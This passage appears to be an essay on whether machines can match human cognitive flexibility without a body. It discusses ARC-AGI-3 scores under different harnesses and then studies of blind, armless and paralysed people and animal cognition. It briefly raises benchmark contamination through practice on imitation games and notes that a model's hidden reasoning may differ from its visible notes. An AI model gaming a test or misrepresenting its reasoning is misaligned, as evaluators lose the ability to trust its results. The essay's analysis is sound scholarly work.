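The foundation's standard harness keeps a model's replies from turn to turn, including any notes it makes for itself, but discards the private reasoning behind them. OpenAI's Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders objected to this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). They were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8 per cent on these games in July. They found that the model had to work out the game again on every turn, with only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

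Bigio and Sanders kept the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and had it summarise long conversations instead of losing the beginning. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but neither change gave the model any information about the games. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the changed setup seems closer to the conditions in which people played.

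Chollet largely accepted this in his reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers it fair to use settings available to every customer, but not harnesses designed for the benchmark. Different settings make companies' models harder to compare, which he thought acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

A good reason to exclude specially designed harnesses is that the people who design them may have done some of the adapting themselves, just as Deep Blue's engineers did. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0 with or without it.

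The same doubt applies to a harness called Schema. It has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported a score of 99 per cent with two Claude models in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* in July. But they tested it only on the public games, and when the first model scored below 80 per cent on a game, they reran the game with a stronger model and kept the better result. The score therefore shows that the models could play these games with the right support, but not that they could do so at first sight.

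ARC Prize now tests models in two ways. The standard harness still gives every model the same simple interface, while a "provider adapter" lets a model use the general memory features its developer designed for it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness in September and 99.9 per cent with the adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still eight times as high. Constantin also notes that, with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", so memory made more difference than the effort setting. But an adapter like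 this isn't enough for every model. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar help in OpenAI's experiment and still scored only 38.3 per cent on the easier public games.

Oddly, Astra scored 35.2 per cent in the standard harness with no reasoning effort but only 17.5 per cent with low effort. This may be because a model that can't reason privately has to reason in its reply, which the harness keeps.

The later scores show the same gap between harnesses. The table gives results on the semi-private games from ARC Prize, *Continual Harness* and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). *Continual Harness* reports the best score at the end of June, and *ARC Prize 2026* covers the results the foundation released on 4 December. The list of scores in ARC Prize's *Results* doesn't identify the harness used for each one, but its highest scores match the adapter scores that Faisal gives.

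| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

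The standard harness measures how well a model performs when it has to decide at each move what to write down for itself. This is useful for comparing models, and the foundation thinks a machine with general intelligence should be able to do it. The adapter score is better evidence on whether a machine can match people, because a machine's memory is part of the machine, and people keep their train of thought when their flexibility is tested.

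The memory can also be visible and work with a freely available model, as in the system that *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes. The system tests guesses about a game's rules with a few moves at a time, then records in ordinary files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. It scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard of the foundation's 2026 competition, running for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent on the final private games. People had prepared both specialised systems for this kind of game, but not for the particular games they met.

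### What Astra wrote down

Astra's notes suggest how it did so well. In one game, the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms by clicking on controls. ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a shorthand for this, in which it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. It also listed the coordinates of the control for each operation. In a different game, it recorded the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and that it wasn't carrying anything.

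The notes amount to a small world model, which Astra used to plan its moves. The earlier models saw that a key turned the bucket, but they had no world model and didn't use what they saw to make a plan.

Astra went further in a version of the test that let it run programs. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to deal with combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. People in the foundation's study had no such tools, or even a notepad, so the foundation doesn't treat this version as a direct comparison with them.

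In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) says he has campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, and that he feels vindicated because Astra now does this openly. The notes support his view that such models help. They give less clear support for building frameworks for objects and space into a machine from the start, since Astra may have learned to make these models in training. OpenAI hasn't explained enough about how Astra works to settle this, which Marcus also complains about.

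The notes are also incomplete evidence of how Astra reached its best score. With the adapter, it could rely on private reasoning that the foundation can't see and that might not look like the notes.

### Fewer moves, but more money

ARC Prize reports that, with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected that machines might solve the games but would need much more exploration than people. Programs that try everything still do, but the leading models seem to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules.

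Counting moves favours a patient player, however. A model can reason for any length of time before pressing a key, and none of that reasoning counts as a move. The people had about 20 minutes per game and received $5 for each one they finished, with no bonus for using few moves. Some probably pressed keys to see what would happen because that was quicker than thinking. This may explain part of Astra's lead, but it doesn't explain how Astra finished nearly every level of games it had never seen.

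People cost much less than Astra. The foundation paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, nearly 27 times as much. The gap is smaller when measured per finished game. If people finished 42 per cent of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each finished game would cost about $35 including the bonus, roughly a tenth of what Astra's cost. The true gap is probably smaller still, since the private games are harder for people.

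ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity to run a human brain for a whole session would cost about 0.6 cents. Comparing this with the price of using a model doesn't show how much less energy people need, because that price covers much more than electricity. Cost also matters more for whether anyone would use a machine as flexible as a person than for whether one is possible. Frieder's system, moreover, got fairly good results with a single graphics card.

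### Could the models have practised?

The two earlier versions of the test give some reason for suspicion. In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 with his definition of intelligence in 2019. GPT-4o scored 5 per cent on it in 2024, but that December OpenAI's o3, which had been trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry scored 24 per cent on it in 2025, and Faisal gives 91.25 per cent for the best one in 2026.

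The foundation thinks practice explains some of this progress. Models receive these grids as numbers that stand for colours, and Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta without being given the code, presumably because its training had included many such puzzles. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from the successes. With enough practice puzzles, any new one will be close to one the model has trained on. This is much like the nearest-neighbour table that Chollet described in 2019.

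A system can also reach the correct answer through a rule that the puzzle's designer never intended. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell describes giving o3 and two other models a simpler set of grid puzzles and asking them to state the rule as well. When the models got the grid right, they gave the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. Otherwise, the models' rule was either wrong or fitted the examples without using the idea the puzzle was about.

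ARC-AGI-3 is harder to beat with a wrong rule, because one that happens to fit the first level is likely to fail on a later one, as Opus 4.7's teleporting theory did. Practice on the older puzzles doesn't seem to be enough either. In ARC Prize's list of scores, the model Inkling 2 Small got 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

Developers could still have trained their models on imitations of the new games. The format has been public since March, and people outside OpenAI can't check what Astra practised on. If it did practise on imitations, the general form of the test was familiar, though it still had to discover the rules and goal of each private game. Most people have also played video games. The results therefore seem to be good evidence that a bodiless machine can learn new games of a familiar kind about as well as people can, but weaker evidence that it would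 do as well with a kind of task that it had not practised and its developers had not anticipated.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Open problems in mathematics provide another kind of evidence, because they have no known solution for a machine to recall. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that any network that stays in one piece when any single link is removed has a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. Faisal reports that the foundation's 2026 review also mentions OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside force, and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude. That hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

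These proofs are strong evidence against the idea that a bodiless machine can only repeat what people have written, and against Landgrebe and Smith's view that language models are narrow systems. The proofs may recombine known methods, but people also solve new problems that way, and doing so is part of cognitive flexibility.

The proofs show less about how machines handle surprises, because a mathematician states the problem exactly and the rules of logic don't change halfway through. A machine can also try thousands of approaches and discard those that fail. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, hides the goal and penalises failed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the conjecture but scored only 7.8 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games in the standard harness. A person who could solve a famous open problem could probably also learn a simple video game, but in a machine one ability is poor evidence of the other.

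Card sorting is much easier than ARC-AGI-3, because an ARC-AGI-3 player may make dozens of moves before learning whether any of them helped. But models did far better on both tests when they had room to work things out, so a low score may reflect the test's restrictions rather than the models' ability.

### When nobody can check the answer

Mathematics, card sorting and ARC-AGI-3 all have clear criteria for success, such as whether a proof is valid or a game level is finished. People often have to adapt to situations that lack such criteria. Someone who reorganises a school after a flood, for example, may never find out whether another plan would have been better.

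Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. One explanation is the usual way of training models to reason. Developers reward a model for correct solutions, so they need an automatic way to check its work. This is easy for a proof or a computer program but hard for a plan to reorganise a school.

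The foundation made a similar argument in *ARC-AGI-3* in April. It said models could automate a field only if they already knew enough about it and the field gave exact feedback, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field in this way. The proofs fit this claim, since mathematics has a vast literature and strict standards of correctness. The ARC-AGI-3 games fit the knowledge condition less well, because they use almost no specialised knowledge and models mastered them within six months. They still meet the feedback condition, although the feedback comes only at the end of each level.

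*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "Welcome to the AGI era" after Astra's success. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation called Astra's result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra had reached AGI. It noted that ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Bauschard also considers the result a major advance, but sees no proof of open-ended invention or of human-level intelligence across the full range of real life.

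Marcus calls the robustness of Astra's world models the key question. He expects many problems in open-ended real-world tasks and the best performance where answers can be checked. He made this prediction on launch day and called it very tentative, but it is reasonable. A model that describes a grid of 4,096 cells in precise shorthand is given every fact that could matter except a few hidden rules, while the head of the flooded school has to decide which of the parents' complaints to act on and whether to trust the builder's estimate.

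Roli and colleagues could similarly object that a designer had already programmed everything that the objects in each game could do. A player couldn't use the bucket as a hat unless the program allowed it, so the games don't test whether a machine can find uses that nobody had anticipated. Astra did meet part of their challenge, because it worked out which of its discoveries were useful without any sign that it was getting closer to a goal. That result counts against the broader claim that a system without a living body can't discover by itself what matters in an unfamiliar situation.

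Ordinary computer work is somewhere between the games and open-ended tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 72.6 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of using everyday software, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes. This is a smaller improvement than in the games, and Astra still failed more than a quarter of the tasks. Like the games, these tasks have checkable results, so open-endedness can't explain all the failures.

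It is hard to measure how far models fall short on open-ended tasks, for the same reason that it is hard to train models on them. People who judge the results often disagree, and may be more impressed by a plausible plan than a good one. People also get little feedback on such tasks and may be worse at them than they think. A fair comparison would require giving people and machines the same problems and following the results long enough to tell good decisions from lucky ones. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that, according to Faisal, require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

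## What can be learned without particular senses or movement

ARC-AGI-3 shows how flexible a machine can be without a body, but not whether people's flexibility depends on having one. One way to find out is to study people who have lacked a sense, or the use of their limbs, since birth or early childhood. If flexible thought depends on bodily experience, they should have trouble with things they have never seen or done.

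### Colours that people have never seen

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind person might learn that marigolds are yellow, for instance, but think that yellow was a texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 adults blind from birth cards with animal names in Braille. The participants ordered some of the animals by size or height, and sorted 30 of them into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. Sighted people did the same with printed cards.

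As a group, the blind participants ranked the animals in almost the same order as the sighted ones, but individually they drew fewer distinctions. For example, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows.

Blind and sighted people sorted animals into similar piles by shape and texture, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. For colour, the correlation was only 0.35. Sighted people put polar bears with sheep and swans, and pigs with flamingos. Blind people made no such piles and barely agreed with one another.

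Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can infer that it has fur and is shaped rather like a bird, but nothing about a pig's life implies that it is pink. If blind people learned what things look like by remembering descriptions, we would expect them to know colour best, because it was the easiest of the three for sighted people to describe.

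Kim, Bedny and two others went on to study colour itself in 2021. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, report that only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow, while all the sighted ones did. Yet both groups thought two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars, because a stop sign's colour matters to its function. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), blind people also understood why two bananas are likely to match. They could apply such reasoning to objects that were entirely new to them, and Barratt, writing in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, says they made inferences about these objects from the category alone, much as sighted people do.

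The results for new objects are the most relevant to flexibility in this work. The blind participants lacked some facts that sighted people learn by looking, but they still seem to have been able to reason about unfamiliar objects.

Hauptman's study asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults to guess how many colours various manufactured objects have. Both groups guessed that a fairy tale book has more colours than an instruction manual. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children, and that colours grab a child's attention. On average, a blind person's guesses correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for a sighted person's. Seeing objects evidently helps, but people can infer much of the answer from knowing what the objects are for.

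### Movements that people have never made

When you watch somebody play the guitar, your brain activates some of the commands you would use to make the same movements. According to one influential theory, this internal imitation is how you immediately understand what the guitarist is doing. Somebody born without arms can't imitate the guitarist in this way, so the theory implies they should be worse at recognising what other people do with their hands.

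Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five people without arms. The participants watched an actress mime actions such as cutting with scissors, in clips that began at a third of a second and gradually got longer. They needed to see no more of each action to recognize it than people with arms did.

The researchers showed an actor as only 12 moving dots, placed at the head and main joints. Compared with people who had arms, three of the five participants without arms found arm actions, such as playing the violin, harder to recognise than leg actions. The other two didn't, which the researchers took as evidence that sight can be enough to recognise actions even in very poor viewing conditions.

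Vannuscorps and Caramazza have since changed their minds. For their 2023 paper, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, they tested three more people without arms. Again, the participants recognised mimed actions as efficiently as anyone else. But when the actions were shown only as dots, the seven of the eight participants who had legs recognised a median of 10 of the 20 arm actions and 18 of the 20 others, compared with 14 and 17 for people with arms. The eighth, who had no legs either, did worse than the comparison group on both. All eight recognised nearly every one of the same arm actions in ordinary video.

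Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that silent imitation is a back-up. We normally recognise a familiar action by sight, but imitating a puzzling one may help us keep it in mind while we work out what it is. This gives some support to the idea that bodily experience makes thought more flexible, because the participants had difficulty only with the dots, which were new to them. The support is limited because they still recognised half the arm actions, and the task was to interpret moving human bodies, where having a similar body is most likely to help.

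Other evidence is also mixed. Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, found that people born with only one hand made more errors than other people, including amputees, when judging whether a picture showed a left or a right hand. But *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people born with facial paralysis recognise expressions they have never been able to make. They may have developed unusually good visual skills to compensate, so their success shows that a brain can recognise expressions this way, but not that most brains do. This matters less for machines, because a machine would need only one method that works.

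The description "born without arms" covers a range of bodies. Four of Vannuscorps and Caramazza's eight participants had fingers or hands of some kind, and one had working hands just below the shoulders, so the group's lack of experience with arms was severe but not always total.

### Children who have hardly been able to move

Spinal muscular atrophy destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Type 1, a very severe form, appears in the first six months of life, and untreated children never learn to sit up. Babies normally spend much of their time reaching for things, dropping them and crawling after them. If thinking develops out of this activity, children with type 1 should fall behind in their thinking.

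*Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children* (Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 22 untreated children aged 3 to 11. The children had taken Raven's matrices, a test in which they choose the missing piece of a pattern from six options. An examiner pointed to each piece in turn and the child signalled yes or no, sometimes only by moving their eyes or eyebrows.

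Their median IQ was 120, compared with an average of 100 in the general population, and none scored below 100. The ten most severely affected had never been able to hold up their heads, but each had an IQ of at least 110. Two of them, aged 10 and 11, couldn't speak and scored 3 and 4 out of 64 on a movement test. Thirteen of the 22 completed a grammar test, and their median score was typical for their age.

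Raven's matrices are closer to a test of flexibility than questions about bananas are, because the child has to work out the rule behind each pattern. However, the scores may overstate the group's ability. The study did not include 52 of the 74 children with type 1 who came to the clinic, some because they had no clear way of signalling yes and no and ten because their records were incomplete. Some of those 52 may have found the tests too hard. An examiner who knows the answer can also accidentally give it away, for instance by pausing at the right piece.

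*Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* describes an earlier study of 96 children and adolescents that also found normal intelligence. But only 18 of them had type 1, and some of those were borderline cases. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1*, however, reports on two children with type 1 whose thinking was impaired.

The most serious contrary evidence comes from children who have received the new drugs for the disease. In *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026) assessed 32 of these children, aged 18 to 30 months. Their median cognitive score was 85, at the bottom of the normal range, and 14 scored below 85. Children with better hand control tended to have higher cognitive scores, with a correlation of 0.65. This fits the idea that toddlers learn to think partly by handling things.

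The correlation has other possible explanations. Some of the cognitive tasks required the children to reach for or handle objects, so clumsy hands could have lowered both scores. Biagi and colleagues also mention that the disease may affect hands and thinking separately, or that the two may depend on some of the same brain circuits. They found no clear link between thinking and overall movement. The treated toddlers moved much better than Zappa's children but had lower cognitive scores. Their median on the same movement test was 51.5 out of 64, compared with 13 for the more severely affected of Zappa's two groups and 32 for the other. The ages and cognitive tests differed, so the cognitive scores aren't directly comparable, but they give little reason to think that more movement alone is enough for better cognition.

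Fifteen of the children in Zappa's study drove powered wheelchairs, some with a tiny joystick, and all but one of the children went to school or kindergarten, so they weren't wholly passive either. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that flexible thought needs normal movement in childhood, but they can't show that it can develop without any movement at all.

### The two lessons of Helen Keller

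Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and became an author and lecturer. In 2021 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, used her education as evidence that language can make up for missing senses. He suggested that a language model might therefore understand a great deal without a body. Melanie Mitchell replied that Keller's own writing shows how important the senses and the body are. Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev side with Mitchell in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, because Keller's teaching relied on the senses she still had.

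The most famous episode in Keller's life supports them. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into one of Keller's hands while water ran over the other. Thorbecke (2026) points out in *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language* that Keller was connecting a word with what she called a "wonderful cool something", rather than with another word.

The two sides are mostly discussing different parts of Keller's education. She learned what water is by touching it, but she could only have learned about most colours, distant countries and dead kings from what other people told her. This is close to Harnad's proposal that people learn the meanings of some words through their senses and the rest through descriptions. Her life is good evidence that the part learned through the senses can be surprisingly small. It isn't evidence that this part is unnecessary, as Agüera y Arcas's argument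 requires, or that touch in particular is essential, since she had to touch the water that a sighted child could see.

She had also heard and seen for a year and a half. Four deaf-blind students from a Soviet project at a school in Zagorsk graduated in psychology from Moscow State University. According to Efimov and colleagues, all four had lost their sight and hearing only after learning to speak, though the project's supporters said they had been deaf and blind from birth. Two could still hear a little, and two could see well enough to get around the city on public transport. Dubrovsky, one of those colleagues, was a leading critic of the project at the time, so this account isn't neutral. If it is right, their degrees show little about what people can learn without either sense.

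None of these people lacked every sense and all movement at once, so their cases don't show what would happen to someone who did. Being able to live without either one of your kidneys doesn't mean you can live without both. Blind people can feel the shape of a cup, children who can't lift their heads can see and hear, and Keller could touch and smell. Everyone in these studies also got hungry and tired, and had a living body to look after. The evidence therefore counts against the need for any one sense, or for normal limbs, but not against the need for a body of some kind.

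They also had human brains, which may come partly prepared for the world. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that people born blind judge the similarities between birds differently from sighted people but still have brain networks specialised for living things. A brain can also reuse an idle region. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that in people born blind, areas at the back of the brain that normally handle vision respond to language. A machine that has never had a body may lack both this preparation and the ability to reorganise itself in this way.

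### Rating words without a body

Language models come closer to lacking all senses and movement, although many have now learned from images as well as text. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 English words on 18 features with those of several thousand people. Seven features, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, didn't involve any particular sense or movement. Six were about how much one experiences a thing through a particular sense, such as a flower by smelling it. The other five were about how much one experiences a thing through actions with a particular part of the body, such as the hands or the torso.

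The questions are a little like French's question about banana splits as medicine, since nobody teaches us how much a flower involves the torso. The models at first replied that they had no body with which to experience things. The researchers therefore asked how much "human beings" experience each thing, so the ratings test a model's knowledge of people.

Xu's team then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another. For the seven features that didn't concern the senses or movement, the four models did no worse than another person in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement.

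GPT-4, the strongest of the models, had all six of those successes with the senses and movement. For actions of the hand and arm, it agreed with individuals better than they agreed with each other. This may be partly because a model gives a typical answer, which will be closer to most people's views than one person's unusual opinion. The pattern also varied between companies. When the researchers looked at which words the models treated as similar, OpenAI's models did worst on movement, but Google's did about equally badly on movement and the senses.

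Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were trained on images and text, while GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text. GPT-4's match with humans improved most over GPT-3.5's on features that people associate with sight, including how easy a thing is to picture and how much one experiences it by touch. The strength of this association accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and about 26 per cent from PaLM to Gemini.

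GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, so pictures may not explain all of the improvement. But better training in general wouldn't obviously improve the visual features more than the others. The gain in touch suggests that one sense can supply some of what another would have taught, since GPT-4 had never touched anything. It may have inferred how things feel from pictures and text together, much as blind people infer an animal's shape from its kind.

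Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may rarely describe how they move, or knowledge of movement may depend on moving. More video might close much of the gap if the first is right, but not if the second is. Asking people born without arms to do the same ratings would help show which explanation is right.

The four main models all date from 2023. Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, a later Chinese model, which did about as well as GPT-4 and had similar difficulties with the senses and movement. But GPT-4 was much closer to people than GPT-3.5, so the models of 2026 may do better.

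Hauptman and colleagues also gave their colour questions to GPT-4. It made the same distinction between fairy tale books and manuals, but its guesses correlated at only 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people. It began one explanation about manuals with "Most I've seen", as a person would. Hauptman and colleagues call this version of the model text-only, while Xu's team counts an early GPT-4 among the models that had learned from images. If both versions had learned from images, the colour test isn't clear evidence of what language alone can teach.

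Even a clear gap in word ratings wouldn't show that a model was less flexible. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* asked blind and sighted people to mime words and list features of what the words stood for, and found that the groups shared a great deal of knowledge but differed in the details, most of all for animals. Those differences don't show that blind people cope less well with the unexpected. Xu's team found no clear overall link between how concrete a word was and how well the models matched people, although Lakoff and Johnson's view that abstract ideas grow out of bodily ones might suggest that the models would have particular trouble with abstract words.

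Matching human word ratings isn't evidence of flexibility either. GPT-4's ratings of how pleasant words are closely matched people's, with a correlation of 0.93, but its successor GPT-4o failed nearly all of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Researchers would have to give the same models both kinds of test to find out whether those that know least about movement are also the worst at adapting.

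## Whether different brains and networks arrive at the same abilities

The studies of blindness, missing limbs and paralysis couldn't show whether a differently built brain can be flexible, because everyone in them had a human brain. Animals provide some evidence. If similar behaviour requires similar structures, animals that solve the same problems should have similar brains. How similar the brains look depends partly on whether one compares whole brains, circuits or cells.

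### Ravens that plan for tomorrow

Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, trained five hand-raised ravens to do both. Four birds learned to open a box of food with a stone of the right size, and four learned to trade a token for food with an experimenter. The researchers then took the box away. An hour later, in a different place, they offered the birds a tray with the stone and three useless objects. They returned the box 15 minutes after that, so a bird had to choose the stone and keep it until then.

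The birds chose the right object in all eight first attempts, four with the stone and four with the token, and then used it in six. With a 17-hour delay, they chose and used the stone 89 per cent of the time and the token 96 per cent. They chose the stone or token over food on the same tray about 73 per cent of the time, although they always took the food when neither object was there.

Kabadayi and Osvath tested whether the stone had simply become attractive because it had led to food before. They had the birds walk past the box, or the experimenter who bartered, just before choosing. With the reward so close, the birds took the stone or token every time. If they had merely liked these objects, the delay shouldn't have affected their choices. But seeing the box might also have reminded them of the food, so the result doesn't prove that ravens imagine the future as people do.

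The best evidence of flexibility may be that one female, on her ninth trial, found a way to open the box without the stone. The researchers hadn't planned for this and had to drop her from the later tool tests.

### A brain without a layered cortex

In mammals, much of the brain's surface is neocortex, a sheet of cells that usually has six layers. Birds have large clusters of cells instead, and anatomists once concluded that birds were incapable of advanced thought. Güntürkün and Bugnyar (2016), in *Cognition without Cortex*, compared parrots and the crow family with apes on abilities such as self-control, reasoning by elimination and keeping track of hidden objects. They judged the birds to be on a par with the apes, although the birds' brains weigh 5 to 20 grams and the apes' 275 to 500. They concluded that complex cognition doesn't need a layered cortex.

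Güntürkün and Bugnyar also found that bird and mammal brains are more alike than they look. In mammals, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is important for planning and holding things in mind. Birds have an area near the back of the brain that does similar work. In both areas, cells stay active while the animal remembers something, and damage impairs performance on the same kinds of task. Güntürkün and Bugnyar inferred that there are only "limited degrees of freedom" in how a brain capable of complex thought can be built.

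Researchers have since found layers and columns in bird brains that resemble those of the neocortex. According to *Conscious birds*, however, these occur only in sensory areas. Birds therefore seem to plan with an area that lacks the layout anatomists once thought essential.

### Did birds and mammals inherit the same circuits?

Birds and mammals last had a common ancestor about 320 million years ago. Similar circuits inherited from that ancestor may show only that the two groups are related. The more independently the circuits evolved, the better the evidence that flexibility needs a particular organisation and that few others would work.

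Three studies in *Science* in February 2025 addressed this question. In one, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) studied a circuit with three stations. The first receives signals from the senses, the second combines them and the third sends the result to other parts of the brain. They labelled new neurons in chick embryos to find out when each station formed, and compared the results with those from mice and geckos.

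The stations formed in different places and in a different order. In one chick circuit, the receiving neurons were among the first to form, whereas in mice they form after other neurons. The excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, also developed into different types in chicks and mice, but the inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, were much more alike. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the circuits evolved separately and converged on similar functions.

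That conclusion depends on the stated assumption that a circuit inherited from a common ancestor must still develop in an equivalent way. Some biologists instead treat cells as related if they use similar genes, wherever the cells come from in the embryo. The second study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, also found that birds share most inhibitory cell types with mammals and reptiles, while many excitatory types have diverged. The third, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, compared the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses, and its results suggest that birds and mammals inherited some of the same genetic tools.

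Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports that specialists disagree about which side of the old debate was right. Maria Tosches thought it was the side that argued for separate evolution, Onur Güntürkün thought the results better reflected the other side's ideas, and Fernando García-Moreno, who led the chick study, said both were right. They disagree partly about what counts as the same circuit. Birds and mammals seem to have evolved much of the circuitry separately, using some parts they had both inherited.

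None of this directly explains how ravens plan. The studies looked at chickens, and the circuits Rueda-Alaña described handle the senses, so we learn more from this work about how brains process sights and sounds than about how a bird decides to save a stone for the morning.

### Thinking with eight arms

The octopus is harder to reconcile with the view that intelligence needs a brain like ours. It has about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a dog, but according to *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, three-fifths of them are in its arms. The central brain has 45 to 50 million. About 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the arms and the lobes behind the eyes, which is one fibre for every 10,000 neurons in the arms. The brain can start or stop an action, but the arms control the details of the movement.

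Octopuses unscrew jars, escape from aquariums and carry shells to use as shields. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* says that octopuses and their relatives evolved flexible behaviour and problem-solving independently of vertebrates. Their learning circuits are laid out very differently from a mammal's, but according to *Cephalopod Behavior*, experience changes the strength of connections between neurons in much the same way in both.

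Unscrewing a jar, as an octopus can, is less demanding than choosing a tool for the next day, as a raven can. The octopus is therefore weaker evidence that a nervous system unlike ours could support human-like planning, but it gives better evidence that useful problem-solving doesn't require control to be divided between brain and limbs as it is in vertebrates.

These animals count against a strict version of the no-shortcuts presupposition, that flexible behaviour requires the anatomy of a human brain. But they all have neurons and a living body, and descend from a long line of ancestors that had to survive, so they can't show whether a machine could do without these things. Although a raven can save a stone for the next day, none of these animals has the full range of human flexibility.

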